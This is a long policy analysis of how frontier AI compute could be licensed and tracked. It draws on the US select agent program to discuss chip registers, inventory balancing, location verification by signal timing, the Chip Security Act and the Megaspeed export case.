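For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at the research organisation RAND studied seven American compliance regimes, in sectors including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. They did not study FSAP, but the strictest of their models has nearly the same steps: registration, a security plan, approval, inspection and continuing audits.

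In this example, Congress would pass a law giving the job to an agency within the Commerce Department. Developers would submit details of their training runs through a secure portal, including the estimated FLOP, the type of model and the source of the computing power. The agency would place each developer in one of three tiers. Those with runs above 10^26 FLOP would have to defend themselves against theft by foreign governments and allow government testers to try to break in. Those between 10^23 and 10^26 would meet basic standards and undergo a yearly audit. Those below 10^23 would register their models and certify their own compliance. This last tier has no stated lower limit, so read literally it could include a student's project.

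Penalties would rise in stages. A developer that failed an audit would first get a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. Fines would start at $100,000 for late reports and similar lapses, and at $10 million for systemic failures, plus a daily penalty of, for instance, $5 million. The agency could also halt training or release, and publish the names of offenders.

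A footnote caps total fines at a share of annual revenue, for example 2 per cent. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the cap would be $400 million, and a critical violation would reach it after 78 days. For a new developer with large investments but revenue of only $100 million, the cap would be $2 million, less than the opening fine for a critical violation. The power to halt training would therefore matter more than the fines for this kind of company, which might be tempted to take risks. A cap based on spending would suit such companies better.

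RAND's second model would apply only to developers that sell to the federal government. They would have to pass an independent security assessment to receive an authorisation lasting perhaps two years. The Congressional Research Service notes that some agencies similarly make the biosafety manual a condition of their grants, so its guidance becomes compulsory for biology laboratories that take the money. The weakness of both approaches is that privately funded laboratories and developers with no government customers can ignore the conditions.

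The third model is certification by an industry consortium, and the fourth is self-regulation with government help, such as shared intelligence and access to staff-vetting programmes. Mitch and colleagues expect these two models to cost companies less but provide less security. They also found that the industry-led schemes in their sample, for electricity and payment cards, relied on government-authorised powers that the AI industry lacks.

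They don't recommend one approach, because they think the choice depends on how dangerous one believes frontier AI could become. If the harm could be catastrophic, they consider mandatory rules justified. Voluntary models have a more basic problem for a register of clusters, which is that some of the sites that most need to be on it have owners who would rather not register, and only a legal duty would make them do so.

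### Which legal power could carry it

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, ranks existing US government powers by how useful they would be for tracking and licensing AI, and puts FSAP last. The case for extending FSAP is that it already has a licensing system, and that AI models that could help someone make a pathogen are relevant to its work.

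The argument for using FSAP rests on a broad phrase in the 2002 statute, which requires the health department to establish safeguards "to prevent access" to listed agents for terrorism or other crimes. If an AI model could help a terrorist make one of those agents, the department might claim that controlling the model is such a safeguard. But the department reads its powers much more narrowly, and Bullock and colleagues think a court would probably strike down a licensing system built on this phrase alone. The department also lacks the staff and expertise to regulate frontier models in general, although it might manage a scheme limited to models designed for biology.

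Bullock and colleagues rank the Defense Production Act first. This Korean War law gives the president wide powers over industry. Section 705 allows the government to collect information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and President Biden's executive order appears to have relied on it for its reporting rules. The Commerce Department had mostly used this power for one-off surveys of particular industries. A permanent duty to report would stretch it, though Bullock and colleagues were not persuaded by the legal objections critics had raised by 2024. The act was then due to expire in September 2025, so a register built on it would depend on Congress renewing it.

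The same act might support a crude form of licensing. Title I lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence, so in theory a president could reserve scarce AI chips for companies that met safety conditions. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and Bullock and colleagues think it is unlikely to be used this way.

Export controls and emergency economic sanctions also rank high, but they deal mainly with foreign buyers. The government can attach conditions to federal contracts, which would reach the same companies as RAND's second model. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 might allow the president to shut down computers in a national emergency, but that power could not be used for routine licensing.

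Bullock and colleagues conclude that existing law could not support full oversight of frontier AI. Their survey suggests that a register could start operating under existing powers, at least for a while, because it only requires companies to provide information. Licensing, however, needs an act of Congress.

In 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have come close to creating a register. Companies that were developing the most advanced models, or had the hardware to do so, would have filed quarterly reports covering the past quarter and their plans for the next six months. In reply, the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) called for a register of every large group of advanced chips in the country, down to the individual processors. Chaudhry, the contact named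 on the submission, also proposed this register elsewhere.

The institute wanted reports that could be checked against one another. Data centres would report the type and number of their chips, developers would report which hardware they had used, and chip-makers would report large sales and who the buyers were. The institute adopted the executive order's cluster threshold but suggested in a footnote that one ten times lower might be better. The Commerce proposal depended on that order, which has since been revoked.

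### What the law registered in December 2026

By December 2026, several laws and bills required some kind of registration or reporting, but none created a register of AI clusters.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it registers or records |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1577 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Data centres of 10 MW or more, and their energy use |
| H.R. 9183 | Federal bill | Environmental effects of AI sites above 50 MW |
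| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers |
| Illinois's frontier law | Passed | No clusters; its duties fall on developers |
| EU AI Act | In force | General-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Outside verifiers, under licence, and reports from developers |

AB 1577 comes closest to a registration regime for compute clusters, though that is largely incidental to its purpose. According to KALW's *Governor Newsom signs bundle of data center regulations*, it directs the California Energy Commission to set up a registry process for data centre operators. When operators switch on a data centre, they must give the commission its name, address, floor area, expected peak power and on-site generation, and they must report any substantial change later. Every year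 they must also report its maximum load, the electrical capacity of its computing equipment and its energy consumption for each month. Operators of existing data centres must file the annual reports too.

None of these fields covers chips, customers or training runs. An analyst could still use the electrical capacity to estimate the largest number of AI chips a building could hold, and at 10 MW the law covers sites with only about 7,100 H100s. But Mondaq notes that the law sets no deadline for the commission to create the reporting process, allows the data to be published only in anonymous, aggregated form, and exempts publicly owned facilities and publicly funded research and national security sites. The commission's list of large buildings would be useful if the law let it share the details with an AI regulator, but the commission would have no say over what happens inside the buildings.

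The federal bill, H.R. 9183, has a higher threshold and a narrower purpose. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), operators of AI sites above 50 MW would have to report their environmental effects to the Environmental Protection Agency each year. The bill counts a connected group of facilities as one, so an operator could not avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into separate buildings. The executive order's definition covered only a single data centre, so it lacked this protection. The bill's penalty is weak, however, because the agency could fine an operator only if the report was more than six months late, and the bill specifies no amount. It also provides no extra money to run the scheme.

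The other American laws concern developers. New York requires frontier developers to register from November 2026, shortly before its RAISE Act takes effect. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to one sponsor's office, the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. With a register of developers, the state knows whom to call after an incident, but it still has to find out where that developer's chips are.

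The EU registers models. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission publishes a list of the models it considers a systemic risk. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Developers do not need permission before they train a model.

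President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards, but no court can enforce it.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most ambitious of the federal bills. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as publishing information on models, managing catastrophic risks, reporting incidents and undergoing independent audits, with lighter rules for smaller developers. The licence the bill creates is for the auditors. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea and supports the bill, explains that the government could revoke an auditor's licence if its work proved unreliable. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make developers fix problems early, not only once a catastrophe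 is imminent. FSAP instead licenses the laboratory and has federal employees inspect it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July 2026, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). An authority that could suspend a licence would need developers to have that ability, though the bill's description does not mention licences.

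All the federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027. The next Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, and Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, was already rewriting it. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Lau and colleagues give no indication that it would add a register of clusters.

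### The case against licensing

The burden of compliance is the most familiar objection, and FSAP provides some evidence for it. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite, more than 20 per cent of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security upgrades. The literature review that reports these figures finds the evidence on lost innovation contradictory. Banking is a worse precedent, as American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, according to an estimate that Egan and Heim cite.

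They reply that a rule for frontier computing would affect only a few customers of a few very large providers, while banks have to check almost everybody. This seems right as long as the threshold stays high, but it would not hold if registration began at a single server.

A second worry is that licences protect the companies that already have them. Mitch and colleagues report that security rules for defence contractors keep some small firms out of the market, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, which seldom have their own security teams. Large AI companies could also help write standards that suit their existing practices.

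How serious this is depends mostly on the threshold. If compliance costs $10 million, it would add about 5 per cent to the $185 million cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, and a company that can afford the run can probably afford the licence. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which MIRI would ban training, costs less than $2 million. A licence required at that level would cost more than five times as much as the computing, and only rich companies would apply. If algorithms improve and governments lower the threshold in response, a scheme that at first affects only the largest companies could end up protecting them from competition.

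To address this, RAND proposes making the duties proportionate to the risk, with help for smaller firms. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, since a small developer working on a dangerous model needs strong security as much as a large one does.

The most influential objection in Washington is that regulation would let China catch up. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict security rules could slow American developers while Chinese developers face no comparable rules. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, warned in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that fifty different state laws would put the United States behind. Her related argument supports one federal system over many state ones, and a federal system could include a licence.

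Licensing might also protect an American lead. The strictest tier of RAND's mandatory model is meant to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights, and a developer that trains quickly but loses its weights to a rival gains little from its speed. How much this protection offsets the delay from licensing depends on how well the required security works against a capable state, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

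Licensing could cause long delays. One FSAP applicant faced a year's wait, and at the recent rate of growth, the largest AI site would more than triple in size in that time. A simple register avoids this delay. For a licence, the law could approve applications automatically unless the authority objects within, say, 30 days. This would protect developers from a slow agency, but an agency without enough experts would then approve risky sites by default.

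## What a complete inventory of AI chips would require

The federal rule *§ 121.17 Records*, published in the eCFR, requires a laboratory registered with the Federal Select Agent Program to keep an inventory entry for every select agent in long-term storage. The entry gives the agent's name and strain, how many vials the laboratory acquired, when and from whom, and the building, room and freezer where they are stored. Staff log who takes material out, who puts it back, what they used it for and what finally became of it. If someone destroys a toxin, the record must show how much, when and who did it. The laboratory must explain in writing any discrepancy between the records and what is in storage, and it must keep all these records for three years.

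Sending an agent to another laboratory normally requires government approval before shipment. Handing it to a colleague under the same certificate requires only an internal record of the agent, the quantity, the date and the two people involved. A laboratory that loses material must report the loss immediately and submit a detailed form within seven days.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2022), laboratories don't have to inventory working stock, the material staff are using in a current experiment. The guidance suggests treating material as stored after roughly 30 days without use. Laboratories must inventory toxins even while using them, and must record how much is left in each vial after every use. AI chips need the stricter toxin rule because regulators care most about the chips in use.

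The guidance lets a laboratory list, for example, 14 vials of mouse lung from one experiment under a single reference number, as long as staff record the number of vials and note each one they remove. A chip register could list the chips in one server the same way.

Laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Eight were record-keeping errors, and in the other case the laboratory recovered the material. So when a laboratory's count doesn't match its records, the most likely explanation is a clerical mistake. But the figures cover only losses that somebody noticed and reported, so they would not include a culture that a scientist grew in secret and never recorded.

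Clerical mistakes would be a bigger problem for chips because there are so many chips to record. A register of ten million chips with one wrong entry in every thousand would contain 10,000 mismatches, and investigators would have to distinguish these from thefts.

### From the wafer to the scrapyard

An AI chip begins on a silicon wafer, a disc on which a factory makes dozens of copies of the same circuit at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make the most advanced generations of chips in 2023. TSMC in Taiwan makes the vast majority of Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafer, discards the faulty circuits and joins the good ones to memory. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro build the packaged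 chips into servers, which they sell directly or through distributors.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every powerful AI chip at the point of manufacture. The packaging plant is probably the best place to start. Before packaging, the factory counts wafers, and some AI chips contain more than one circuit, so a record made earlier would not match the chips buyers receive.

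| Step | What to record | Who has the record now | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Wafers started and working circuits obtained, by design | The factory | Circuits have no individual entry yet |
| Packaging | A permanent identity for each finished chip | The packaging plant and the chip designer | Rejects and test samples may leave without an entry |
| Server assembly | Which chips are in which server | The server maker | Repairers swap chips between servers |
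| Sale | Buyer, ultimate owner and intended site | The designer, server maker or distributor | The buyer may be a shell company |
| Installation | Site, network and date of first use | The site operator or cloud company | Chips can wait in warehouses for months |
| Resale | New owner and new site | The two parties to the sale | Neither may tell the maker or a government |
| Scrapping | Proof of destruction | The owner or a recycler | An owner can report a working chip as scrap |

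Chip designers, factories and server makers are few, and they already count their output because they sell it. The US government also has some power over these stages of production. A rule it issued in November 2026 tightened existing controls on chip factories and packaging companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

After the first sale, the records get much worse. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, cannot reliably tell where chips end up after they first leave the country. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. If those were H100s running at 30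 per cent of peak, they could perform 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold, in about 48 days.

The think tank CNAS (2025) proposes that BIS use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership. Belfield would go further and hold the last recorded owner responsible for a chip that goes missing. Sellers would then have a reason to check their buyers and report sales promptly, because they would remain responsible for a chip until they reported its sale. But the rule would do little to deter a shell company, which has very little to lose.

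A chip may also pass through several owners, each assuming someone else is tracking it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, Georgetown University, September 2026) recommends that one body know where each chip is supposed to be, even as it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or an independent company.

Scrapping offers an easy way to cheat, because an owner can declare a working chip broken and then sell it without leaving a gap in the records. A laboratory that destroys a toxin has to name the person who destroyed it. A chip register should probably require more, such as returning the scrapped chip to its maker.

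### The fields in each entry

A useful register needs at least six fields for each chip or server:

- **Identity.** A permanent number that nobody can move to another chip.
- **Owner.** The company that owns the chip, and whoever controls that company.
- **User.** The company whose work runs on it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.
- **Location.** The data centre, or the warehouse or carrier that has the chip for now.
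- **Network.** The other chips it can work with on one job, including any at linked sites.
- **Status.** In transit, in storage, installed, under repair, scrapped or missing.

A chip's identity should never change, and its owner would update the owner and location fields only occasionally. But a rented chip can have several users in a day, so it would make more sense for the operator to keep the detailed usage records and report only large customers, as in the cluster licence sketched earlier.

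*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and estimates that one could be ready in under a year. That timeline seems plausible for new chips from a few cooperative makers, but it is optimistic for chips already in use, which may have been resold several times.

To find existing chips, Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on several years of sales records from chip-makers and distributors. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that states should identify their stockpiles soon and limit small buyers' direct purchases, since these buyers could rent computing from a cloud company instead. Limiting these purchases would keep the register short, but it would make universities and start-ups depend on a few large companies, some of which compete with them.

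### Balancing the books

Accountants and nuclear inspectors check an inventory with the same sum, and it works for chips:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − scrap − physical count = amount unaccounted for

Suppose a site starts the year with 50,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships 5,000 elsewhere and scraps 1,000. It should end the year with 64,000. If a count finds 63,400, then 600 are unaccounted for, and either the records are wrong or the chips are no longer there.

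The same sum can be tried on the whole world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip-makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and that the stock had tripled during the year. The opening stock was therefore about 6.7 million and the receipts about 13.3 million. Sales between owners cancel out when the whole world is one account. Epoch AI gives no figure for scrap, so this calculation leaves it at zero. About 16 million H100e were operating, which gives:

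6.7 million + 13.3 million − 0 − 0 − 16 million = 4 million H100e

Epoch AI estimated the 16 million H100e in operation by assuming that chips start work about three months after sale and taking the total sold by the end of September. The gap of four million H100e between chips sold and chips operating comes from that assumed delay, not from missing chips. If the delay is six months, about 12 million were operating and the gap doubles to 8 million. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, and of weeks later that year. But a chip-maker may record a sale when it delivers to a server maker, well before any cloud company receives the chip.

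To separate this delay from real losses, the physical count has to include chips in factories, lorries and warehouses. Say the companies holding them could produce serial numbers for 3.8 million of the missing 4 million H100e. That would leave 200,000 unaccounted for, which is 1 per cent of all the chips sold. At 30 per cent of peak performance, they could do a great deal:

200,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s

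10^26 FLOP ÷ (6 × 10^19 FLOP/s) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or 19 days

A register that was 99 per cent accurate could miss enough chips to reach the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order in under three weeks. If it missed only 0.1 per cent, or 20,000 H100e, those chips would be enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

This is a worst case, because missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners. Running 200,000 of them in one place would take about 280 MW, and a site that size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. A site with 20,000 chips needs only 28 MW.

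Unlike uranium powder, which inspectors have to weigh or measure, chips can be counted exactly. A chip register therefore needs no allowance for measurement error, and any discrepancy means that either a record is wrong or a chip is missing.

A register can balance and still be wrong. If someone steals chips and records them as scrapped, the expected stock and the physical count fall by the same amount. Chips left out of the opening stock don't show up in later balances either. If the register starts 200,000 H100e short, the missing chips will become a smaller share of the world's stock as it grows, but all 200,000 will still exist outside the register.

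Random audits would catch some gaps in the register. Belfield thinks they would probably be enough, since a frontier cluster needs so many chips. If 1 per cent of the chips on the register are missing, an auditor who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). But the missing chips may all belong to one reseller that the auditor doesn't visit. Finding a gap also doesn't show whether it came from a typing error or a smuggling ring, a problem laboratories have with most of their reported losses.

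*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes another check, compute accounting, in which a site's declared uses should add up to nearly all the computing it did. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its customers' declared work comes to 50 million chip-hours and its chips were active for 70 million, the site would have to explain the other 20 million. Sensors outside a chip can't easily measure how fast it is computing, so inspectors would need other checks as well.

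### What the public already knows

Much of what outsiders know about the world's AI chips comes from Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* says that Epoch estimates sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Epoch's H100e totals are based on peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the 19-day figure above is rough.

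Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This concentration makes a register easier to compile, because accurate reports from five companies would cover most of the computing power. The remaining 29 per cent is about 5.8 million H100e, or 29 times the 200,000 in the example.

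Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 5 million H100e. Almost 4 million of that comes from Google's own TPUs, with an uncertainty range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The uncertainty about one company's TPUs is therefore seven times the 1 per cent error. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the total. That figure excludes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 A100s and H100s were shipped to China in 2024.

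Users are harder to track than owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
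| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38 per cent of the 16 million operating. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range, probably because most of its chips were in two large, well-studied data centres. Google DeepMind has the widest, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and the rest of the company. Google presumably knows, so a legal duty to report the division could resolve the uncertainty.

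By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and building permits to locate 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. No comparable public list of sites exists for the other 56 per cent. Such data do not identify individual chips, but a regulator could use them to check what companies declare. If Google registered only 3 million H100 equivalents, for instance, the regulator would have good reason to ask about the rest of its computing power.

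### Checking that a chip is where its owner says it is

A secret key stored inside a chip identifies it more reliably than a serial number on a label, which a smuggler can copy. The chip uses the key to sign its replies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the H100 already has a protected area that could support such a check.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a location check in which a server in a known place sends a chip a signal, the chip sends back its authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away.

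A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may have moved or the network may be busy. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near the server, but it can't prove that the owner has moved it. A smuggler can delay a reply but not speed it up, so to fake a nearby location he would have to extract the chip's secret key and put a computer with a copy of it near the server.

GPS would be more precise than timing, but its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that timing is precise enough for export controls, where often only the chip's country matters. It recommends combining timing with a central chip register. Without one, an official might know that a chip is in Malaysia but not whether it is supposed to be there.

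Timing doesn't work on a chip that is switched off, however. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) points out that timing reveals little during shipping and storage. Assuming the one-quarter delay, about 4 million H100e would have been outside the check at the end of 2025. US authorities have also secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments that they thought were likely to be diverted to China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

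CSET recommends timing checks for most chips, followed by physical inspections in suspicious cases. An independent operator certified by BIS would run the servers, so that neither the chip-makers nor their customers would be checking themselves. CSET expects the system to produce useful leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also thinks the method's weaknesses have had too little discussion.

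Some companies are introducing checks of their own. The Abu Dhabi company G42 plans to build monitoring, location checks and cryptographic tracking of American chips into its data centres, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. G42 needs US government approval to buy those chips, so it has a strong reason both to make the system work and to make it sound impressive. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips.

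### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make checks like these compulsory for exported chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that chip-makers would also have to share credible information about diversion. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The same month, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

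The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism for covered chips. The mechanism could be a timing check, or an audit or inventory at the approved site. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text asks for "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones. An owner who knows the date could borrow chips to stand in for missing ones, or move others out of sight. The criticism is fair, although the text doesn't prevent the department from choosing random dates.

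At the start of December 2026, the bill was not yet law. Mondaq reports that the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version through a manager's amendment, a package of changes proposed by the senators in charge of the defence bill. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were still circulating revised wording in November, after the Nvidia scandal increased support for export controls. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both favoured adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill.

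Even if the Act passes, it would not create a complete inventory. It covers only chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would miss Colossus 2 and every other cluster in the United States. It would also check where chips are without recording who uses them.

### Megaspeed and the renting of restricted chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, shows how slowly the present system can work. In 2024, US authorities began investigating whether it had diverted AI chips to China. In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*, and the next month Nvidia put the company on an internal list of customers it would not sell to.

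Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, only on 23 November 2026, about 18 months after asking for the records. Megaspeed says that it obeys US export controls. BIS cites a "significant risk" that the listed companies will divert chips, which is weaker than proof that they already have (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*).

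Companies on the list need a licence to buy American technology, and The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) says the government will probably refuse. Blacklisting Megaspeed doesn't account for any chips it already had. With a register, investigators in 2024 could have checked the chips at each site against a list of serial numbers. They would have known sooner where to look, though not whether the company was lying.

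Export licences cannot replace that list. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Counting those licences as deliveries would have overstated the number of chips in China by that amount.

A company can also use a restricted chip without possessing it, so an inventory could record every chip's location correctly and still not show who uses it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s but could apparently rent them in other countries. Demand rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where companies built data centres partly to serve Chinese customers.

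The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that it will provide more than a certain amount of computing to companies based in China or 21 other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000:

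12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. At 30 per cent of peak performance, 750 H100s would take about 14 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but 51 days to perform 10^24. The limit applies to several data centres together if they share work.

The rule also applies after delivery, so a foreign data centre that later starts renting restricted computing to a Chinese company needs permission. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

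This helps fill in the owner and user fields of an inventory, but many separate suppliers and data centres will hold the records, and no one has to combine them. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its export rules, and that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access.

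### Security, privacy and cost

Nvidia has publicly objected that chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The worry is reasonable, since a feature that lets an official disable a chip could let an attacker disable a whole data centre. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the Act explicitly forbids such features. But the passage it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring a kill switch, which doesn't stop a company from adding one.

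A timing check can work without the ability to turn the chip off. *The Closing Window* goes further and calls for future chips that must prove their location to run. This would make evasion much harder, but it is close to the kill switch that supporters of the Act say they don't want. A faulty update or a broken connection could then shut down lawful users' computers, including a hospital's.

Timing checks don't expose the data a chip is processing, and they give only a rough location. The privacy risk comes more from the register, from which a foreign spy could learn where the largest clusters are and who uses them. The laboratory rules require controlled access to inventory records, and a chip register would need at least as much protection. Chips at military and other secure sites without an internet connection could not respond to a remote server, but CAIS Action Fund points out that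 the Act would allow audits there instead.

IAPS estimates that a software-only timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost of location verification feasible but "non-trivial", and its preferred system also includes an independent operator and some inspections. Even several million dollars would be small beside the $300 million shipment to Russia. Staffing is the harder problem, because more alerts won't help an agency that lacks people to follow them up. Avellar reports that BIS already struggles to enforce its rules with its small budget and outdated technology, and that the $450 million the administration requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap.

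Industry and lawmakers also disagree about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster co-sponsors the Act and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia's decision to require location checks from some cloud providers makes his account more believable.

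CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether tracking would damage foreign buyers' trust in American technology. Buyers who dislike tracking could turn to Huawei, which has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed. An American law can't easily make Huawei register the chips it sells in China, so a complete inventory would need the Chinese government's cooperation.

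## Finding laboratories and clusters that were never declared

Inspectors can check a freezer against its records only if they know the freezer exists. FSAP relies mostly on holders to come forward, and many have failed to because they had forgotten what they owned.

### Forgotten samples

In January 2024, CDC said that institutions had found select agents or toxins they were not registered to hold in at least 100 cases since 2003. Many of the samples came from studies by scientists who had left without handing them over to anyone. Some were labeled with obsolete names for the organism. Others were in laboratories that had stopped using them, in some cases decades before the rules existed.

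That is about five reported finds a year, and the real number is probably higher. CDC repeated the figure of "at least 100" in a September 2026 notice, according to Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), although it had said in 2024 that reports were still coming in.

The most alarming find was smallpox virus, which by international agreement only two laboratories in the world may keep, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. In July 2014, Food and Drug Administration staff found six vials labelled "variola", the virus's scientific name, in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. The vials dated from the 1950s, and the CDC found live virus in two of them. They had been in a federal building since before the register began, but were never registered because nobody knew they were there.

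CDC wants to require anyone who discovers an unregistered agent to report it immediately on a new form. Until now, laboratories have used a form designed for thefts, losses and releases. CDC proposed this requirement in January 2024, but its final rule that December (Federal Register, 2024) changed only the list of agents and left the rest for later. The public could comment on the new form until 9 November 2026.

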